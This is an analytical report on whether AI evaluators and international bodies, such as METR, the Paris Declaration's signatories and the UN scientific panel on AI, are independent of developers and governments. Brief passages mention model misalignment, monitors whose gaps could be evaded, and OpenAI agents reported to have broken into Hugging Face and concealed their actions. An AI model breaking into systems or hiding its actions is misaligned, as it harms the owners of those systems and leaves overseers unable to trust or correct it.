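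Shares cause a more direct conflict, because a single decision can change their value. Developers pay many employees partly in shares, which the employees often keep after leaving. Under OpenAI's exit documents until May 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage the company. After journalists reported the condition, OpenAI dropped it and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. A former employee who had made that promise could hardly have written a critical report on OpenAI for a public institute without breaking it.

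Evaluators can also have a financial interest in strict rules. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety sponsored a California bill that would have required large developers to hire outside auditors. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI systems. He gave up his stake after critics pointed out that he could profit from the bill, which the governor later vetoed.

Friendships with AI companies' employees can also create conflicts of interest, and are harder to give up than shares. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates frontier models, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the disclosure and compares METR with an accounting firm, where an accountant who had lived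 with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges concludes that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The disclosure establishes a conflict of interest, but METR's published reviews are better evidence of whether it is biased.

### Information

An evaluator without legal powers depends on the developer at almost every stage:

1. The developer decides whether to allow an evaluation at all.
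2. It chooses which models and documents the evaluator sees, and for how long.
3. The evaluator does its tests, reads the documents and writes a draft.
4. The developer checks the draft and may remove confidential material.
5. The public reads what is left.
6. The developer releases a new model, and the evaluator has to ask for access again.

The sixth step gives evaluators a reason to be polite at the third step. The fourth and fifth steps can mislead the public even when the evaluator is honest.

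#### METR's review of October 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. In one section, it argued that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. METR assessed that section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were judging Anthropic's own account of its evidence.

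The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

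The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it, but its control over the information still limited what outsiders could know.

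Anthropic had the right to veto METR's whole review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed some wording after Anthropic's comments but none of its conclusions. The veto gave Anthropic an opportunity to influence the review that it apparently did not use, but METR could report this only because Anthropic allowed it to publish.

#### More access, more redactions

METR had agreed to that review under older terms. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team's six members can publish their conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic provides their equipment and workspace and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.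 This is a kind of operational dependence, though evaluators could hardly work inside a company without it.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not check its reasoning.

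The greater access did not make METR noticeably less critical. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

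METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, even though it depends on the company for access. This is evidence that Anthropic doesn't simply control METR, but it doesn't rule out milder bias, because outsiders can't see whether METR softened or withheld other criticisms.

Developers can also refuse to take part in voluntary reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but METR could not have forced a developer that expected bad results to join. If the most careless companies are also the least willing to give access, these reviews will make the industry look safer than it is.

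#### Would legal powers be enough?

Amodei has compared evaluators like METR's with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, disputes the comparison in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. METR can publish a complaint, but it cannot fine Anthropic, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

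Legal powers help, but a regulator that has them may still depend on what a company chooses to tell it. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. The FAA had the right to ask about the software but did not know what to ask. Because of the deception, neither the FAA's report on pilot training nor the aircraft's manuals mentioned the software, which played a central part in two crashes that killed 346 people.

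An international AI body would have less access to the evidence than the FAA had, particularly if it could test models only with the developers' consent.

### Agenda

Developers can also influence an institution before it exists, by suggesting what it should do and who should run it. This is normal lobbying, and governments would write worse rules if they never spoke to the people who build AI. But officials may end up considering mostly the options that companies bring them.

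One earlier case comes fairly close to documented influence, with stronger evidence than most claims of this sort. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. *Time* obtained the paper and reported in June 2023 that the European Parliament's version of the law matched that request. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's lobbying may not have been decisive.

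#### The G7 lunch

On 17 June 2026, G7 leaders had a closed-door lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France, with about a dozen technology executives. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international forum for testing models. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lunch produced no binding commitments, although Canada reacted favourably. Constantin's account relies on CNBC's interviews with two anonymous people who knew about the discussions.

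The developers had reasons to like these ideas. An American-led coalition would probably start from rules they already follow and would leave out their Chinese competitors. But Amodei was asking for leadership from a US government he did not control. Five days earlier, it had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the order was still in force.

Canada's later plan for a Technology Stability Board resembles Altman's forum, but that doesn't show the idea came from him. Governments had been testing models since 2023, and Prime Minister Carney named the Financial Stability Board as his template. At the lunch, which Bangladesh and Barbados did not attend, the heads of three American companies could put their plans directly to the leaders of the world's richest democracies.

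#### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI developers signed the same document, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six states and ten companies, adding the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, and Elon Musk's xAI is on neither list.

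The signatories jointly promised to follow strict safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". In their own paragraph, the developers were much more cautious, agreeing to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing what it already does. Their promise to build in ways of shutting models down, including during training, has fewer conditions.

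Only political leaders signed September's Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which asked for mandatory testing. Canada endorsed both that call and a document that developers also had to accept, in which the demand for testing was weaker.

The companies may have weakened the declaration, but no published draft shows who added the qualifications. France and the United Kingdom were not among the original signatories of the Call, so either could also have wanted softer wording. The declaration set no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

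### Do calls for regulation protect the companies that make them?

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and the government might be able to block training or a release. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios.

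#### The charge

Rules often cost a small company proportionally more than a large one. If an audit costs $10 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $50 million spends 20 percent. The start-up may give up or sell itself to the larger company.

Sacks had made a similar argument in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill classed models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations as frontier systems, the same figure the EU uses to presume systemic risk. Sacks accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets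 cheaper. If the price of a $50 million training run halved every year, a start-up could do the same run three years later for about $6 million and would face rules meant for the largest developers.

Sacks has interests of his own. He is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in start-ups, the companies he says the bill would hurt.

Some critics on the left share Sacks's objection to AI companies writing the rules but disagree with him about whether rules are needed. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump foolish for opposing regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A slowdown benefits whichever company is ahead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for one.

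#### The reply

Amodei argues in his defence that the plan would restrict his own company first. Anthropic would have to pay for the audits, let outsiders watch its research and wait before using its best model, and a government with the power to block training could block Anthropic's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that people had accused the company of regulatory capture before. In November he wrote that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily verify that claim, but they can confirm that Anthropic let METR in before any law required it and that METR then published criticism.

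Amodei's competitors have taken the idea of slowing down seriously. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace in September, even if it reduced growth. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day at the start of December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). However, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. The rivals may agree because they all worry about the same danger, but slowing down together would also let each of them spend less on the race. Competition authorities are suspicious of such agreements between large companies for that reason.

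#### Costs to the author and costs to rivals

The two sides are partly arguing about different things, because a rule can be expensive for the company that proposes it and still help that company by hurting competitors more. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a 2009 law that let the government regulate tobacco. The law restricted Philip Morris's own advertising, but smaller rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because a company that can't advertise has trouble winning customers from the market leader.

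The waiting period in Amodei's plan could help or hurt Anthropic, and its effect depends more on which models it covers than on Amodei's motives. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the rule covers only models as strong as Anthropic's newest, Anthropic loses its lead while it waits 90 days. If it covers both companies equally, the gap stays about the same. If it also covers start-ups far behind them, it protects both leaders.

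Rules can strengthen large companies even when those companies did not ask for them. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers and the market became 17 percent more concentrated. Google gained ground on smaller firms, although it had not designed the law to do this. Similarly, an AI law could entrench Anthropic even if nobody had captured the legislature. It is also possible for a law passed by a captured legislature to happen to reduce risk.

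In late 2026, the regulatory capture that Sacks warned of in Amodei's plan was still only a possibility. The plan had not protected any company's market, because Congress had not passed it, and Sacks had better access to the White House than Amodei did.

### Governments with developers of their own

Keeping companies away from an international body would not remove commercial interests from it, because many governments have a *national champion*, a company whose success they treat as a national goal.

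France is the best-documented example in AI. Cédric O, its digital minister until 2022, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, which lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed codes of conduct for developers of these models instead. President Macron argued openly that Europe risked regulating things it no longer produced. The final law kept binding rules but exempted many open models, including most of Mistral's at the time, from some of them. France's position clearly matched Mistral's interests, and a former minister connected the two. It is harder to know whether France would have taken a different position without Mistral, because France has often opposed rules it thinks will hold back its industry.

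Other governments' ties give them opportunities for the same kind of influence:

- Canada promised up to C$240 million in 2024 to help Cohere, a Toronto developer, get computing power. It now proposes a board that would evaluate such companies' models. Canada and Cohere both signed the Paris Declaration, as France and Mistral did.
- The UK department responsible for the AI Security Institute also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. On the day in February 2025 when it gave the institute its present name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.
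- Singapore belongs to the evaluation network, and its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026.
- China hosts WAICO, and Chinese developers are likely to be among the main suppliers of the AI products that it helps members find.

None of this is improper in itself. A French minister who promotes Mistral is doing part of the job. The conflict starts when officials from the same government tell other countries that Mistral's model is safe, or decide how strict an international test should be. Malawi has no developer to protect and might judge the model more neutrally, but it would need someone to do the testing. If every government with a stake in a developer had to stand aside, an international testing body would lose most of the members that know how to test AI models.

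## Is the UN scientific panel on AI independent and representative?

The UN Panel is freer from government control than most scientific bodies of its kind, and its 40 members come from 37 countries. Its independence from AI companies and donors is harder to judge, because outsiders can't see its members' financial interests or how much its donors gave.

### The Panel's mandate and rules

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Panel a narrow mandate that excludes military AI. Its members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Once a year they must summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in a report that is relevant to policy but makes no policy recommendations. They can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects.

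After an open call, the UN Secretary-General recommends 40 people to the General Assembly, which appoints them to the Panel. He has to weigh expertise, range of disciplines, gender, geography and countries' different levels of technological development. UN employees cannot serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The affiliation limit stops Google from having three seats, but it does not limit the industry as a whole, so twenty companies with two employees each could fill the Panel without breaking that rule.

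Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A June 2025 draft of the resolution, also titled *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only encouraged disclosure, so governments made the rule stricter during the negotiations. But they did not specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public can see them or when a member must stand aside. They were clearer about donors, allowing companies and foundations as well as governments to support the Panel as long as their contributions are made public.

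### Choosing the members

The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. About one applicant in 65 got a place. The Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

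Governments had considered giving themselves a larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes a May 2025 draft under which a committee of 20 would have appointed the panel's members. States would have elected half the committee, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other half. The final resolution left the shortlist to the Secretary-General alone.

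The General Assembly approved his list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American representative called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe. The United States also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. That complaint has some merit, because although the criteria were public, many of the 2,600 applicants must have met them, and nobody had to explain why one qualified applicant was chosen over another.

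Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member. Its representative said that the expert nominated by Russia managed a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a potential conflict of interest. The official list of members gives Andrei Neznamov's post as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, so he works for the bank but does not run it. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank, which develops its own AI models. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had other reasons to object, but Neznamov does have a conflict of interest. Panel members employed by Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have similar conflicts, and their employers have more at stake in frontier AI than Sberbank does.

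### Counting the members

The *Panel Members* page of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists each member's nationality and usually a current post. The table sorts members by nationality into the UN's five regional groups, with the United States and Türkiye in the Western group, as the UN does in elections. The population shares are approximate.

| UN regional group | Panel members | Member states | Share of world population |
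|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 29 | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 54 | 58% |
| Africa | 8 | 54 | 19% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 33 | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 23 | 4% |

Africa's share of the seats is close to its share of the world's population but well below its share of UN member states. The Western group's share of seats is far larger than its share of either, and Asia-Pacific has less than half the seats its population would suggest. This is partly because the panel can have at most two members of any nationality, whether the country is as populous as India or as small as Latvia.

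Of the panel's 40 members, 23 come from high-income countries, eight from upper-middle-income countries, six from lower-middle-income countries and three from low-income countries. These figures use the World Bank's income groups at the time the members were appointed and count Ethiopia as low-income. High-income countries account for more than half of the panel but about a sixth of the world's people. Some of the 23 come from small or non-Western countries, such as Chile, the United Arab Emirates and Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people.

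The next table sorts members by their main post on the official list. A member with both a company job and a professorship counts under the company if the list puts that job first.

| Main post | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | Includes two members each at Princeton and ETH Zurich |
| Company | 7 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
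| Public research body or programme | 3 | CSIRO (Australia), AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab (China) |
| Non-profit or news organisation | 2 | PATH, Rappler |
| None listed | 2 | – |

Companies employ fewer than a fifth of the members, which is low for a field in which industry does much of the leading research. But some members employed elsewhere also have commercial ties. At least three of the 26 university staff have founded or co-founded AI businesses, and any of the others could own shares or do paid consulting. Jian Wang, who is listed under public research bodies, founded Alibaba's cloud business, which develops the Qwen models.

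Many members also work outside their own countries. Only two are American, but eight hold posts at universities in the United States. Four of the eight African members have their main posts at universities in Europe or North America. A Senegalese professor at Princeton doesn't face the shortage of computing power that a colleague in Dakar would.

The count can show that the Panel has wide formal representation, but not who wrote the report or whose objections changed it. Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly in June that members chose their own working groups and that most had two or three meetings a week. This arrangement probably favoured members whose employers gave them the time. His co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said that members from developing countries had pressed the Panel to look for opportunities as well as risks. Her account is some evidence of effective representation,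 though as co-chair she has a reason to praise the Panel.

### The critique of July 2026

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July. A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the Panel had not shown how it was independent. They wrote that they had found no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity, but they wanted the Panel to publish enough for outsiders to judge its independence.

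One of the five, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that in 2024 recommended creating the Panel. She may want it to succeed, or she may have preferred a different design. Their publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors. The article disclosed both ties, while the Panel has not published comparable disclosures for its own members.

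#### Members' interests

Tucker and colleagues are right that the report contains no declarations of individual interests, but members do make them to the UN. When the EU asked in June how the Panel dealt with members' ties to technology companies, Ressa said that disclosures were continuous and that the Panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents, according to the automatic transcript of the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that members have promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source.

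These rules would stop Google from telling its employee what to write, but they do less about an employee who sincerely shares Google's view. None of the measures Ressa listed requires members to recuse themselves. As of early December 2026, no public register of interests was known to exist.

Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. A Panel report that describes loss of control over AI as a serious risk could help LawZero raise money. This doesn't mean that Bengio has exaggerated the danger, and readers can allow for his interest because his work is well known. Without a register of interests, they cannot do the same for a less famous member who owns shares in an AI developer.

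#### Donors

The report acknowledges financial and in-kind support from the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and from the Omidyar Network Fund. The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report doesn't disclose how much each donor gave or on what conditions. Naming the donors arguably satisfies the resolution, which requires contributions to be public but does not mention amounts. But a donor that pays for most of the Panel's work has much more influence than one that pays for a conference room, and a list of names doesn't let readers tell the two apart.

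In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". Such ties would be a conflict of interest, but they aren't evidence that the donors changed any findings. Four days before the article, the Panel had published its first brief, on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The brief found that basic security precautions had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. A panel protecting OpenAI's investors would have been unlikely to choose that subject, though it could still have favoured them in subtler ways, such as by not proposing certain other topics.

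#### The secretariat

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat and has policy aims of its own. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and those aims. Some governments had the same worry. Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that states did not want this office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. The office nevertheless helped review the candidates, and its staff now handle fundraising.

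The Panel's control over its content is already partly protected. Three people from the UN's university helped with editing and drafting, and they answered to the Panel on content. Another nine, mostly from UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office, served as rapporteurs, but the report does not say that they also answered to the Panel. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. Publishing the rapporteurs' duties would make that claim easier to believe.

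#### Developers' evidence

The Panel warned that independent institutions for testing AI were still "embryonic". Tucker and colleagues complain that the Panel's own claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them. The reference list gives this complaint some support, as it includes papers or posts by Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and by Meta, Sberbank and Alibaba, which have links to Panel members. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a blog post by a longstanding critic of Anthropic's claims, says that the section on the Mythos model's hacking abilities relies on two Anthropic pages and a post from Mozilla, which was part of Anthropic's programme for early users.

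Citing a developer is sometimes justified, because its paper may be the only account of how it built a model. The critics also object to an estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. That example is weaker than it looks, because the estimate comes from METR, which depends on developers for access but is not a developer itself.

Because the Panel can't demand documents or test models itself, it must either use developers' evidence on frontier models or say very little about them. It could still mark which findings rely only on a developer's own claims, which would take almost no effort.

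#### Priorities

Tucker and colleagues ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk when existing systems already do harm, and they note that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent Panel members. The report says only that it covers "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. Bengio told the General Assembly that the whole Panel had picked the report's seven themes because it thought they mattered most for policy. That does not explain how much weight each theme got.

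Some of the emphasis may come from the earlier International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had relied on it. The report is a respected summary of the research, so ignoring it would have been strange, but using it gave one person's projects a lot of influence over what governments read.

Other critics want different priorities, and no ranking would satisfy all of them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design it. India's representative warned in June that risks should not become the Panel's sole focus, and China's representative wanted capacity-building to be a core issue. The Panel has worked on more than Bengio's subject. In November, two months after its brief on loss of control, it published one on capacity-building.

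#### Disagreement among members

The resolution contains no rules for settling disagreements. When the Assembly appointed the members, the UK's representative urged them to agree on and publish such rules. The co-chairs are the main source of information about the rule the Panel uses, and they have described it differently. Bengio said in June that the Panel sometimes kept to points on which a "sufficient majority" agreed. At the launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", according to the UN's transcript. The report claims a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point.

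These are three different standards. A finding that 25 members support would pass the first and fail the second. Bengio also explained that each member could read the finished text and have a disagreement recorded at the end, but that nobody could veto the majority view. No member recorded a disagreement. The members may have agreed, but they wrote the report in about six weeks, which left little time to draft a dissent. A reader can't tell which findings all 40 members supported and which some only tolerated.

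### Independence from governments

Tucker and colleagues also thought it was unclear whether governments could filter what the Panel publishes. The Panel wrote in its report that it had "exercised full discretion" over the content, and said in a September press statement that its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI).

The IPCC, which assesses climate science, works very differently:

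1. Scientists write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers.
2. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts.
3. Government delegates meet and go through the summary line by line. Every sentence needs consensus.
4. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.

Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing each line, so they mainly influence the summary, which is the part most people read. In Berlin in 2014, for example, they removed charts of emissions by country income group from the summary. Some middle-income countries feared that the charts would strengthen demands for them to cut emissions. The same material stayed in the full report.

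Approval gives the IPCC's summaries unusual authority in return, because a government that has accepted a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in negotiations. But governments can still resist a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of a report on 1.5 degrees of warming, and two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report.

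#### What the UN Panel gains and loses

The UN Panel gains speed and candour because governments do not have to agree on every sentence. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce a full set of reports, according to Oweke. By 21 September, the UN Panel had assessed a security breach from the summer of 2026. Under a consensus rule, the United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership, could have blocked any criticism of an American developer.

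The Panel also loses some authority. The American government never accepted the July report, so it can ignore the findings without contradicting itself. Delegates also learn what is in a summary by arguing over it for a week, while an official who receives a finished report may never read it.

Developing countries may feel this loss more than others. Oweke recalls that their bloc wanted governments to have some say in running the Panel and a larger part in nominating experts during the negotiations. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The result protects the scientists, but it leaves a country like Bangladesh, which has no national on the Panel, little way to shape the report beyond asking questions at a briefing.

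For a panel on AI, freedom from government approval is probably worth more than the authority that approval would bring. A summary that took governments a year to approve would describe models that developers had already replaced, and the states with the most to hide could veto it.

The Panel is not fully independent of governments, however. It relies on voluntary funding, and three of its four named donors are governments. The General Assembly can also reconsider the Panel's mandate in the session that begins in September 2027. The Panel's next annual report is due in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, a few months before governments may decide whether the Panel continues. The prospect of that decision could make some members more cautious, even if governments don't edit the report.

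The Panel can involve governments without giving them a veto. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended letting an advisory council review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. The Panel could also send its draft to every government, publish their comments and explain which ones it had rejected. Bangladesh could then point out missing evidence, and readers could see if the United States had asked the Panel to remove a passage. This would delay an annual report by some weeks, which is acceptable, but it would be too slow for an urgent brief on an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

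## Which safeguards against conflicts of interest work, and what do they cost?

Barring companies from choosing and paying their own auditors is the safeguard with the best evidence. When the Indian state of Gujarat tried this with pollution auditors, and also rechecked their work, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Most international bodies rely on weaker measures, such as declarations of interest, and much less is known about whether those work.

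### Does it matter who pays?

Medicine has the most data on this question, because companies pay for many of the studies of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. This review from Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence, covers more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

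The risk ratios in the table show how many times as often each outcome occurred in sponsored studies as in the others.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
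| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 independent studies found a drug effective, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The result on harms is too uncertain to show a difference. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate quality for effectiveness and low quality for conclusions.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A company can influence a sound study by choosing its question, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. An AI developer that paid for a test could similarly steer the test towards dangers its model was likely to avoid, and a reviewer who checked only the method would miss this.

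Companies may also sponsor drugs that already look promising, which would produce some of the same pattern without any bias. Newer data have the same limitation. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that, among the most cited trials with industry money in those years, 92 percent of those funded only by industry favoured the sponsor, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. An experiment that changes who pays provides much stronger evidence.

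### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. Some auditors charged less than the required measurements cost to take, so they probably skipped some.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 factories at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

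1. **Assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
2. **Pay.** Auditors got a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. **Rechecks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. **Bonus.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

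Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust. Rechecks found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the old system's readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that weren't paying them. Because the auditors were the same, the improvement came from the incentives.

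The factories under the new system also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports as 28 percent. A few very dirty factories account for part of the fall, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of factories that risked severe penalties. The regulator rarely took severe action against small violations, but it threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

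Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. They could not separate the effects of the four parts, but reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped by itself.

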